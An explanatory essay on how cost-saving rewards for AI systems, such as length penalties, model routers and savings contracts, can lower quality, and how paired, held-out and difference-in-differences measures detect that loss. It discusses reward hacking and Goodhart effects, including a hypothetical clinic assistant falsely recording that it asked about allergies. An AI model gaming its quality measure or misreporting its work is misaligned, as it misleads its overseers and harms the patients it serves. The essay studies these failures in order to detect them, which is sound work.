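# Detecting quality loss when AI systems are rewarded for cutting costs

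## Rewards for saving money and what counts as quality loss

AI systems are often cheaper than what they replace, but the people who build or buy them usually want to cut costs further. One way to do this is with a cost reward, which is any training signal, selection rule or payment that favors a system for using less money, time or computation. Such rewards are common and legitimate, but cost is easier to measure than quality, so a system can become cheaper by doing worse work and still look successful. People in medicine and business management had to measure this kind of quality loss long before anyone trained a language model, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

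### Where the reward sits

Developers can reward a model for cutting costs during training. A reasoning language model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers during training, and a numerical score strengthens the better ones. Developers can add a length penalty, which lowers the score of long answers. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the usual reward combines a length penalty with accuracy that a program can check. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and an answer that exceeds the maximum length −1. The score of a correct answer then rises or falls slightly, depending on how much shorter or longer it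 is than the average correct answer to the same question. Wrong answers are not adjusted this way, so a model gets no bonus for a short wrong answer.

The reward can also be outside the model, in the rule that decides which model handles a query. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) defines routing as sending each query to "the cheapest model predicted to answer it correctly". The router learns from past queries and their results to estimate each candidate model's chance of getting a new query right. Nobody has to retrain the candidates, because the router saves money by giving the cheap ones more of the work. If the router overrates a cheap model on some type of question, people who ask that type of question get worse answers, but the monthly bill is the same as if the router had been right.

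A buyer can also write the reward into a vendor's contract. A firm that keeps a share of what its system saves has a reason to make the system save more, whatever its engineers intended. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, does this in its WISeR program. Vendors who review requests for treatment earn a share of the savings, adjusted for accuracy and timeliness, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare.

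These arrangements can be combined. For example, a vendor on a savings contract may install a router that chooses among models trained with a length penalty. It still helps to know which arrangement is in use, because each requires a different comparison. For a training reward, one can run the models from before and after the training on the same questions. For a router, one can also send every query to the expensive model and compare the answers. A savings contract is harder to check because it often replaces work done by people, and there is no way to run the new cases through the earlier staff as they worked then.

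### Quality loss and the things that resemble it

In an invented example, a clinic has an AI assistant that handles messages from patients, and it starts to reward the assistant for lowering the cost per case. The average cost falls from $40 to $30. Over the same period, guideline adherence, the share of cases that the assistant handles as a stated professional guideline requires, falls from 92% to 90.5%.

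Quality loss means lower quality than the baseline would have given on the same cases, where the baseline is the system or practice in use before the cost reward. In the clinic, the baseline is the assistant as it worked at $40 a case. The baseline doesn't have to be perfect. The old assistant already departed from the guideline in 8% of cases, and the cost reward did not cause those failures. Only the new assistant answers messages that arrive after the change, so finding out what the old one would have done requires running it on those messages too. This is a matched comparison. The clinic's two percentages do not come from one, so they do not establish whether the clinic lost quality.

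Three other things can produce similar numbers, or similar savings, and each deserves a different response from the clinic.

One way to save money is to remove waste. The physician and researcher Avedis Donabedian, in *Quality Assurance in Our Health Care System*, observed that some care is wasteful and some is harmful, so cutting it lowers cost without reducing quality. Once that care is gone, he added, any further improvement costs money, and at some point large extra spending buys rather small gains in health. Rewarding lower costs is harmless as long as the savings come from waste. The amount of waste is less certain than the official figures suggest. CMS's *WISeR Model RFA*, the request for applications sent to vendors, puts wasteful spending at an estimated 25% of all health care spending. Donabedian, writing in the 1980s, found only sparse, anecdotal evidence on waste but plenty of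 evidence that care was missing. He wanted to know what a representative sample of hospital admissions would cost after reviewers had cut the useless care and added what was lacking.

A drop in a language model's token count doesn't show whether the model has cut padding or reasoning it needed. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) cut the length of answers by over 70% and reported accuracy above all previous baselines, which suggests that it removed padding. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025), however, argues that a fixed length penalty makes a model cut its reasoning short before accuracy has levelled off. Similarly, sending the same share of queries to a cheaper model can affect quality differently depending on the models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives two results for Hybrid LLM, a router by Ding and colleagues that sent 40% of queries to the smaller of two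 models. When the two were closely related (the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2), an automatic score of text quality did not drop. When the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was the cheaper model and GPT-3.5-turbo the more expensive one, the score dropped by 2.9%.

When a buyer knowingly accepts lower quality to save money, it is still quality loss, but the remaining question is whether the loss stays within what the buyer accepted. *LLMRank* (2025) describes a router whose quality is 1.8% lower than that of GPT-4-1106, one of OpenAI's older models, at nearly a twelfth of the cost. Many buyers would accept that trade. *IPR* (2025) lets the user set a tolerance for how far quality may fall below that of the best available model, and the router picks the cheapest model within it. However, the tolerance applies to predicted quality, which the router learned to estimate from the scores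 of another model that stands in for human preferences. People may also agree to a trade without understanding it. Donabedian thought that the public supported cost containment in health care because people took it to mean cutting waste and trimming hospital revenue, and had not understood that they themselves might go without care they felt they needed.

Adherence and cost also depend on case mix, which is the make-up of the cases a system handles, especially their difficulty. Suppose the clinic moved simple prescription renewals to a web form in the month of the change. The messages left for the assistant would be harder on average, so adherence could fall even if the assistant was as good as ever. Conversely, an influx of easy messages would raise adherence and lower the cost, hiding a real loss in quality. The assistant may even change the mix itself, for instance by passing difficult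 messages to a doctor and keeping the easy ones.

### Paired measures

The standard precaution is to report cost and quality together for the same cases. Such paired measures go back at least to *High Output Management* (1983), by the Intel executive Andrew Grove. Grove worried that people steer toward whatever they monitor. In a passage that *Leadership Library* reproduces, he describes a company that starts to track its inventory carefully. It will probably drive inventory down, which is good until stocks are so lean that any change in demand creates a shortage. He recommended pairing indicators "so that together both effect and counter-effect are measured". For counts of output, he wanted the second indicator to focus on the quality of the work.

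The idea has since spread through management. What Matters, a site on goal-setting, applies it to a motor-racing pit crew, pairing a target for faster stops with one for fewer errors. The newsletter *Every AI throughput metric needs an instability twin* applies it to engineering teams that use AI. It recommends that they write the counter-effect next to every measure of output and mark a gap wherever nobody collects data on it. This takes little effort but is probably uncomfortable.

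Health care uses a similar tool, the balancing measure. IHI's *How to Improve*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, says it shows whether changes that improve one part of the system are causing new problems in other parts. A hospital that shortens patients' stays should check that readmissions are not rising, and one that takes patients off the ventilator sooner after surgery should check that doctors are not having to reinsert the breathing tube more often. In both examples the balancing measure tracks the particular harm that would follow from overdoing the improvement, which makes it more useful than a general quality score. For the clinic, guideline adherence is a reasonable measure to pair with cost. A more specific one might be the share of patients who write again within a few days about the same complaint, or who end up in an emergency department.

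US law also pairs savings with quality. According to CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the statute that lets Medicare test new ways of paying covers those that reduce spending "while preserving or enhancing the quality of care".

Research suggests that a single measure needs a second one alongside it. *Incentivizing performance in health care*, a review of the unintended consequences of performance measurement, found that the literature most often reported measure fixation (chasing the number and forgetting its purpose), tunnel vision, and misrepresentation or gaming. But the prominent complaints in the review's interviews were administrative burden, low morale, and measures that were insensitive to the work, so adding more measures is not automatically better. IHI suggests four to ten for a whole improvement project.

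### Structure, process and outcome

A cost measure needs a quality measure beside it. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, Donabedian (2005, reprinting his 1966 paper) calls quality "a remarkably difficult notion to define" and mentions a study in which 24 hospital and health officials came up with 80 criteria for judging patient care. Health services still use his division of the places where one can look for quality.

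Structure is the setting of care, including the equipment, the staff's qualifications, and how the institution is organized and financed. Process is what the staff do for the patient, including whether they take a complete history, order the right tests and can justify the treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient in the end, such as recovery, restored function or survival. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives examples: for structure, the ratio of providers to patients; for process, the percentage of people with diabetes whose blood sugar was tested and controlled; and for outcome, the rate of deaths after surgery.

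Structure is the easiest to observe but the weakest evidence, because its connection with good care is, in Donabedian's judgment, often not well established. Replacing an expensive model with a cheap one is a change of structure, and the routing results show that it does not necessarily reduce quality. Process is better evidence because it shows whether the system did what competent practitioners would do, though someone has to specify in detail what that is. Outcomes matter most, and Donabedian called them "the ultimate validators" of quality. But they can take a long time to appear, sometimes decades, and they depend on much besides the care. A bad outcome also does not reveal which step went wrong. Most of the measures that health care organizations report publicly are process measures, according to AHRQ, and so is the clinic's guideline adherence.

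In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Donabedian's paper, Berwick and Fox (2016) complain that later readers have turned him into a technocrat with a three-box model. They cite a 1982 article on cost containment in which he and his colleagues said that "a constant vigilant watch over quality" is essential however care is organized.

### Proxies, held-out measures and difference-in-differences

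Guideline adherence is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the clinic's real goal of getting patients the right help. An assistant could follow the guideline exactly and miss something it doesn't cover, or depart from it for a good reason. A proxy can work well while nobody is optimizing for it. Once it is part of the reward, the system is rewarded for raising the number in any way it can, including ways that do nothing for patients.

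A clinic can check for quality loss with a held-out measure, a quality measure it keeps out of the reward so that the system is not optimized against it. For example, if the clinic rewards both low cost and adherence, it might also have a nurse rate a random sample of conversations and never feed the ratings back into the system. If adherence holds steady while the nurse's ratings fall, something is wrong with adherence as a measure of quality. If managers start using the nurse's ratings to choose between versions of the assistant, the ratings become part of the selection rule, and the clinic needs a new held-out measure.

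Difference-in-differences is a method for the situation in which nobody can rerun the baseline. The obvious substitute, comparing quality before and after the change, goes wrong when quality was already moving. *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes* gives the example of California, where cigarette sales were falling steeply before the state's anti-tobacco measure, Proposition 99, came into force in 1988. A plain before-and-after comparison would credit the measure with a decline that was under way without it. Difference-in-differences brings in a comparison group that the new rule did not touch and subtracts its change:

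effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

If adherence fell just as much at a sister clinic that used the same assistant without a cost reward, the reward is probably not to blame. Subtracting the sister clinic's change from the rewarded clinic's change removes fixed differences between them, so the sister clinic can have sicker patients, as long as they were sicker all along. It also removes shocks that affect both clinics equally, such as a bad flu season. *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies* explains that this comparison requires the parallel trends assumption, which is that adherence at both clinics would have changed by the same amount without the reward. No one can observe this directly, and the assumption is doubtful if one clinic also hired three nurses that spring.

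### What the clinic still has to find out

The clinic saved $10 a case, and a process measure fell by 1.5 percentage points. Without a matched comparison or a sister clinic, it can't tell how much of either change came from the cost reward. It also needs to know how many cases the percentages are based on, because a drop of this size could be chance in a few hundred messages but is very unlikely to be in a hundred thousand.

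Next it would have to look at the failures themselves. The extra departures from the guideline might mostly be omitted reminders about flu shots, or they might be cases where the assistant told patients with chest pain to wait until Monday, which is more serious. The average would be the same either way. The departures might also be concentrated among patients who write in a second language or have several illnesses, in which case a few patients would get much worse care while most were unaffected.

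It also matters how the clinic arrived at 90.5%. If reviewers judged adherence from the assistant's own notes, the clinic faces a problem Donabedian raised about doctors' charts, which is whether one is "rating the record or the care provided". He cites a hospital whose pathologist reported an abnormality of the womb in 60 to 65% of the tissue samples from one procedure, when the true figure was between 5 and 8%.

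The $30 saving needs the same scrutiny. It may leave out costs paid from another budget, such as an emergency visit a patient made after a poor answer. If nobody at the clinic wrote down before the change how large a drop in adherence they would accept for a saving of this size, they will be choosing the limit after seeing the result.

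## Why a reward for savings can lower quality

One formula covers most cost rewards:

reward = measured quality − weight × cost

The weight sets how much measured quality the system may give up for each unit of cost it saves. Suppose the clinic scores its assistant by guideline adherence in percentage points and subtracts 0.2 points for every dollar a case costs. The old assistant, at $40 a case, scores 92 − 8 = 84, and the new one, at $30, scores higher at 90.5 − 6 = 84.5. At 0.1 points a dollar, the old one scores higher, 88 to 87.5. If the clinic prefers the new assistant on these figures, it is acting as if saving a dollar were worth at least 0.15 points of adherence, even if it has never written down a weight.

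Because adherence is only a proxy, measured quality and true quality can differ. As a rough sketch, each is a sum of two parts:

measured quality = tracked quality + error

true quality = tracked quality + untracked quality

Tracked quality is the part of good service that the measure captures. Untracked quality also helps patients but doesn't raise the score. Error is anything that raises the score without helping anyone.

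If the weight on cost is too high, the system gives up tracked quality for savings, and the score falls. If the system exploits a flaw in the measure (reward hacking), the error grows, and the score can hold steady while the service gets worse. If the system saves money by neglecting untracked quality, the score doesn't change. So the clinic's adherence figures will show when the weight on cost is too high, but they may look fine in the other two cases.

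### A weight set too high

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a training run that shows the effect of the weight on its own. They first taught Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to solve school mathematics problems step by step. They then trained it further with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 for every token. The table gives accuracy and average length on four sets of problems, before this further training and after 50 steps of it. The average reward is calculated from those two figures.

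| Problem set | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.33 → −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

On GSM8K, the starting model earned an average reward of 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147, and the trained model earned 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209. The trained model got a third fewer problems right, but its reward was 42% higher because the savings added more to the reward than the lost accuracy took away. Nothing malfunctioned, and the measure of quality was sound, because a program can check the answers.

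At a weight of 0.005, the penalty for 200 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer. A token is worth writing only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than half a percentage point, and few single tokens do. The model's reward therefore rises whenever it saves more than two tokens for each percentage point of accuracy it loses. On GSM8K it saved about 2.7 tokens per point. On MultiArith it saved only 1.7, so its reward fell, presumably because training made the model briefer in general, which did not suit every set of problems. With a weight below about 0.0037, the starting model would have had a higher reward on GSM8K than the trained one.

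The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. This reward also penalizes tokens in wrong answers, so the model scores best by giving up quickly on problems it is likely to fail. On GSM-Hard, an empty response would have earned 0, more than any version of the model averaged. Xie and colleagues' own method deducts 0.01 per token from correct answers only, so shortening a wrong answer no longer raises its score. However, a correct answer longer than 100 tokens scores less than a wrong one.

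Xie and colleagues used this run as a baseline to beat and report only one weight, so it doesn't show that length penalties generally reduce accuracy this much. Some penalties preserve it. Still, the run shows that a rising reward isn't evidence that quality has held, even when the quality measure is accurate. Reporting accuracy and length side by side makes the loss easy to see.

### Quality that nobody measures

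Economists studied neglect by human workers long before it came up in AI. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, which models an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent) with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites it as closely related to the problem of specifying rewards for AI.

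In a simple version, a worker divides their time between saving money and taking care, and the employer can measure only the savings. The worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring and is willing to work some hours without a bonus. On a flat wage, the worker will therefore divide those hours however the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for savings, however small, the worker moves all the hours from care to savings, because doing so earns more and is no more tiring. If the work is worthless without care, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even if it can measure the savings perfectly.

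That result depends on three assumptions: the tasks compete for the same effort, the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker will do some of it unpaid. When workers would rather vary their tasks, a small bonus shifts only some of their effort to the rewarded task. More generally, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks that compete with it get harder to measure.

The model applies quite directly to a vendor with a savings contract, because the vendor has staff and a budget to divide. It applies to a language model only by analogy, since a language model does not get tired. But a language model's tokens and computing time are also limited, and it has habits from earlier training, such as explaining its answers, that a new reward may do nothing to maintain.

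*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the argument directly about AI systems. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. A resource constraint limits how far all the attributes can be improved together. The machine improves the attributes in its objective as far as it can.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designer puts only revenue and engagement into the objective. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. (These starting numbers are invented, but they satisfy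 the constraint.) As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four reach 5, which makes 20. The system keeps shifting resources because its objective is still rising. It ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, a total of 14.1, so the designer is worse off than at the start despite the early improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this problem is general under two conditions. Whichever attributes the objective leaves out, there is then no limit to how badly off enough optimization makes the person. The first condition is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. This holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are met. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm. In the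 example above, nothing falls below zero, so the loss is limited.

The theorem also assumes that the machine optimizes until the total stops rising, but a router tuned for an afternoon may stop sooner. It also assumes that the omitted attributes compete for resources with the ones in the objective, which is plausible when the objective is to save those same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the machine holds the omitted attributes constant, though they admit that this is hard to require when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown. Their other remedy is to update the objective regularly to include whatever the person currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

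Xie and colleagues give a possible case of neglect in language models. They tested CoLaR, an earlier method that compresses a model's mathematical reasoning into internal vectors, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 46.1% before CoLaR training and 25.4% after it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Testing only mathematics would have missed this drop. Xie and colleagues attribute it to CoLaR's uniform compression, because their own more selective method lost only 3.8 points. However, they do not report the score of a model trained on the same mathematics without compression, so some of the loss may come from narrow training rather than from compression.

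### Exploiting a flawed measure

When a system exploits its quality measure, the score counts something as quality that is not. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two rewards, a true one and a proxy, over a set of policies, where a policy is a complete way of behaving. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

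J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average totals under each reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, this simplified reward is safe, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the owner rewards only the attic, the reward ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much. Roughly, a reward can safely omit some tasks as long as they matter no more in total than any single task it includes. A cost reward with one quality measure will often fail that test, because many small unmeasured aspects of quality can together matter more than the measured one.

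Skalse and colleagues then prove that safe proxies are very rare. Two rewards are unhackable over all policies, including those that act partly at random, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. Less trivial safe proxies always exist over a finite list of policies. A clinic that chooses among five finished assistants is therefore in a slightly better position than a developer whose training can reach any behavior. But the clinic's own proxy may still be unsafe, because the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists.

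Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, and they wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid it in practice with some care. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five.

A later definition is closer to what a buyer needs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and says hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' version. The example in *Correlated Proxies* is traffic control, with average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two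 correlate under ordinary human driving, but a policy optimized for speed does worse on the true reward than the human drivers did. The base policy has the same role as the baseline in the definition of quality loss, so a matched comparison could detect this kind of hacking, provided that it measures the true goal.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

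In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a clinic tests twenty cheap assistants on 200 messages each, and all of them follow the guideline 90% of the time. By chance alone, the best will score about 94%. If the clinic buys that one, it will seem to get worse, because it will still follow the guideline only about 90% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to handle, because a buyer who expects it can adjust high scores downward. With normally distributed noise, higher scores still mean better systems on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so choosing the highest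 score is worse than choosing a fairly good one.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimization pushes a system outside the range in which someone observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Xie and colleagues' method limits how many tokens it can fold into one internal vector. Raising the limit from three to four shortened the written reasoning from 15.6 to 14.8 tokens and slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K, from 44.2% to 45.0%. At a limit of seven, the reasoning took 12.5 tokens, but accuracy was only 33.5%. Someone who had tested only the lower two limits might have concluded that compression doesn't reduce accuracy. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases.

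In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but the intervention changes the measure without acting on what links the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a model rewarded for length produces long answers that are no better. A cost reward can cause the opposite problem. The clinic might notice that patients in short conversations are the most satisfied, because their problems were simple. If it then rewards the assistant for short conversations, patients with complicated problems will get short conversations too.

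*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known case is the cobra effect, named after a story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A vendor paid for savings could similarly run up costs in the year before the contract starts, so that it has more to save. Vendors and models can also game a quality score directly.

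### When cost stands in for need

Cost can cause harm as a proxy even when it isn't subtracted from a reward. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, a study of commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments. The extra help was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year and used that prediction as the risk score.

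The researchers compared the health of patients with the same score, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk, above which the hospital automatically considered patients for the program, they had 26% more chronic illnesses. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The software therefore scored them as healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

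The researchers then trained two models on the same data, one to predict total cost and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. When the researchers worked with the developer on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the measured bias fell by 84%. These were tests on records, so they show who would have been selected, not whether patients became healthier. Such a clear measurement of a proxy's damage is unusual, and it was possible only because the researchers had the patients' actual health as a held-out measure.

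### Borderline cases

Obermeyer's case belongs with flawed measures, though it doesn't fit neatly under any of the three causes. The developer chose a proxy whose error was larger for one group, and the software reproduced that error. Calling this reward hacking would be misleading, because nobody rewarded the software for spending less and it did not search for loopholes that would raise its score.

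The mathematics run is harder to classify because whether it counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted. If the true goal was accuracy alone, the run fits Skalse and colleagues' definition, since the trained model scores higher on the reward but the starting model is more accurate. If the developer did value a token at half a percentage point of accuracy, the reward was the true goal and there was no hacking, although quality still fell. For finding and fixing the problem, it is more useful to say that the weight on tokens was too high, because the measure of correctness was fine and changing it would not have helped.

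*Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) uses the term "reward hacking" broadly enough to include a model trading accuracy for shorter reasoning. The researchers designed their reward to prevent this. They applied the length penalty only to correct answers and centered it on zero, so that the bonuses for short answers to a question and the deductions for long ones canceled out. The total reward could rise only if more answers were correct. They found that the penalty could still reduce accuracy, so they added a bonus for longer reasoning on questions where some answers were wrong. With that reward, one version of their model used 53% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy, while another used 62% fewer and lost 3.3 points.

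The length penalty had a weight of only 0.0001 in the reward formula, which cannot easily explain that loss. The training algorithm may be part of the explanation, because it rescales the rewards within each group of answers. When all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and rescaling can turn a tiny penalty into a strong push toward brevity. If that happened here, the penalty's effective weight was much larger than 0.0001, and a developer who checks only the formula would not notice.

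One way to tell exploitation from neglect is to check which term of the reward the behavior improved. If the clinic's assistant writes in its notes that it asked about allergies when it didn't, it has raised its adherence score, which is exploitation. If it stops asking how patients are coping at home, which the guideline doesn't mention, it has only saved money, which is neglect. Some behavior improves both terms. For example, an assistant that passes difficult messages to a doctor lowers its own costs and raises its own adherence score. This exploits the way the clinic calculates the score, but the patients may be better off with the doctor. In that case quality hasn't fallen, and the clinic has only been misled about how good the assistant is.

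### The objection that savings come from waste

A defender of cost rewards can reply that this argument assumes there is no waste to cut. If a good part of current spending is waste, as Donabedian thought and CMS estimates, a system can save a lot before it cuts anything useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows for this, since the trade-offs arise once the system has reached the resource constraint. Before then, it can improve the attributes in its objective without taking anything from the others.

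Some language models do start out using more tokens than they need. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, trained two reasoning models with a reward that gives short correct answers a bonus and wrong answers nothing. On GSM8K, the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 720 tokens to 411 while its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.3%. Most of the improvement probably came from the extra training rather than from brevity, because another training method in the same comparison raised the model's accuracy to 85.4% with 702 tokens. The comparison does suggest that the 300 or so additional tokens were unnecessary.

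The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, shortened its answers on the same problems much further, from 1,629 tokens to 218, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. Most of what it cut must have been waste, since accuracy fell so little, but nobody could have detected that drop from the token savings alone. On AIME2024, a set of 30 much harder competition problems, the same model used 29% fewer tokens and scored one point higher, a difference too small to mean much on so few problems.

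A system can cut costs without lowering quality if the cases at hand contain waste, if it removes the waste before anything useful, and if it stops once the waste is gone. A cost reward guarantees none of these. The cost term rewards saving a useful dollar as much as saving a wasted one, so only the quality term can protect useful spending, and only when that spending affects quality that the measure tracks.

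Some tasks also involve more wasted reasoning than others. Xie and colleagues shortened a model's reasoning to about 30% of its original length by compressing randomly chosen stretches. For their 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the easy MultiArith problems fell from 100% to 95.6%. On GSM-Hard, which involves more difficult numbers, it fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they compressed only the text around the numbers, accuracy on GSM-Hard was 51.8%, but the reasoning kept about 80% of its length. Much less of the reasoning on those problems was waste. The clinic could learn from prescription renewals that its assistant asks too many questions, and then mistakenly cut the questions it asks about chest pain.

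## Satisfaction, guideline adherence and outcomes as measures of quality

To measure quality alongside cost, the clinic's managers could ask patients what they thought of the service, check the assistant's work against a guideline, or wait to see what happens to the patients. Researchers who have used two of these measures on the same patients have often got different results, so the choice of measure can determine whether the managers detect a loss of quality.

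### Satisfaction

Satisfaction is a patient's opinion of the service. Clinics collect it by questionnaire or telephone, and chatbot developers collect it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Ratings arrive within seconds from a button and within days or weeks from a survey. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a US survey in which patients reported how often, over the past year, doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. Patients also rated all their care from 0 to 10. Patients are good judges of most of these things, but the questions didn't cover whether the diagnosis was right, which few patients could have judged.

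Patient satisfaction should fall when savings make a service slower, ruder or harder to reach. It usually won't reflect savings that patients can't see, such as skipping a question about allergies or using a cheaper model that fails to flag a drug interaction.

Patients may also be less likely to seek further care after worse treatment. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, phones patients eight days after a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared those calls with physicians' reviews of the same visits. When the clinician had prescribed an inappropriate drug, 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% when all the drugs were appropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients went elsewhere when they felt they hadn't received the medicine they needed, whether or not they needed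 it. The finding is tentative because the researchers noticed the pattern only after the study, and about 39% of patients answered the calls. Still, if a clinic counts repeat contact as a sign of poor care, its results might look worse after it stops prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, even though the change would save money and improve care.

Satisfaction can also stay the same when the quality of care changes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a later trial at Penda that compared clinicians who had an AI tool checking their notes with clinicians who didn't. Physicians who reviewed the records rated the assisted clinicians' treatment plans considerably better, but the 826 patients interviewed about their satisfaction gave a median score of 4 in both groups. Patients never saw the tool,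 and most of what it changed was in the notes and prescriptions, which they had little means of judging.

The best-known evidence against using satisfaction to measure quality of care comes from Fenton and colleagues, who sorted 51,946 adults from the national survey into four groups by their satisfaction in one year and compared their care in the next. The most satisfied group spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied, and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. They had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and used emergency departments less, though the difference in emergency use could be chance. Among the 36,428 people for whom the researchers had mortality data, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of 3.9 years, with a wide uncertainty range of 5% to 53%. The researchers adjusted these figures for age, income, insurance, chronic illness, self-rated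 health and the previous year's spending.

Fenton and colleagues suggest as an explanation that satisfied patients tend to be those whose doctors agree to their requests, including requests for tests and drugs that do little good and carry some risk. But the study was observational, so other explanations remain possible. Very ill people, for example, may depend more on their doctors and rate them more highly. When the researchers excluded patients who had both poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the excess risk rose to 44%. This counts against illness as the explanation but doesn't rule it out. For instance, their list of eight chronic diseases doesn't include cancer, although self-rated health and earlier spending would reflect some of it. They also acknowledge that some people may be inclined both to rate their doctors highly and to seek optional care. They measured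 satisfaction in only one year, sometimes long before the patient died.

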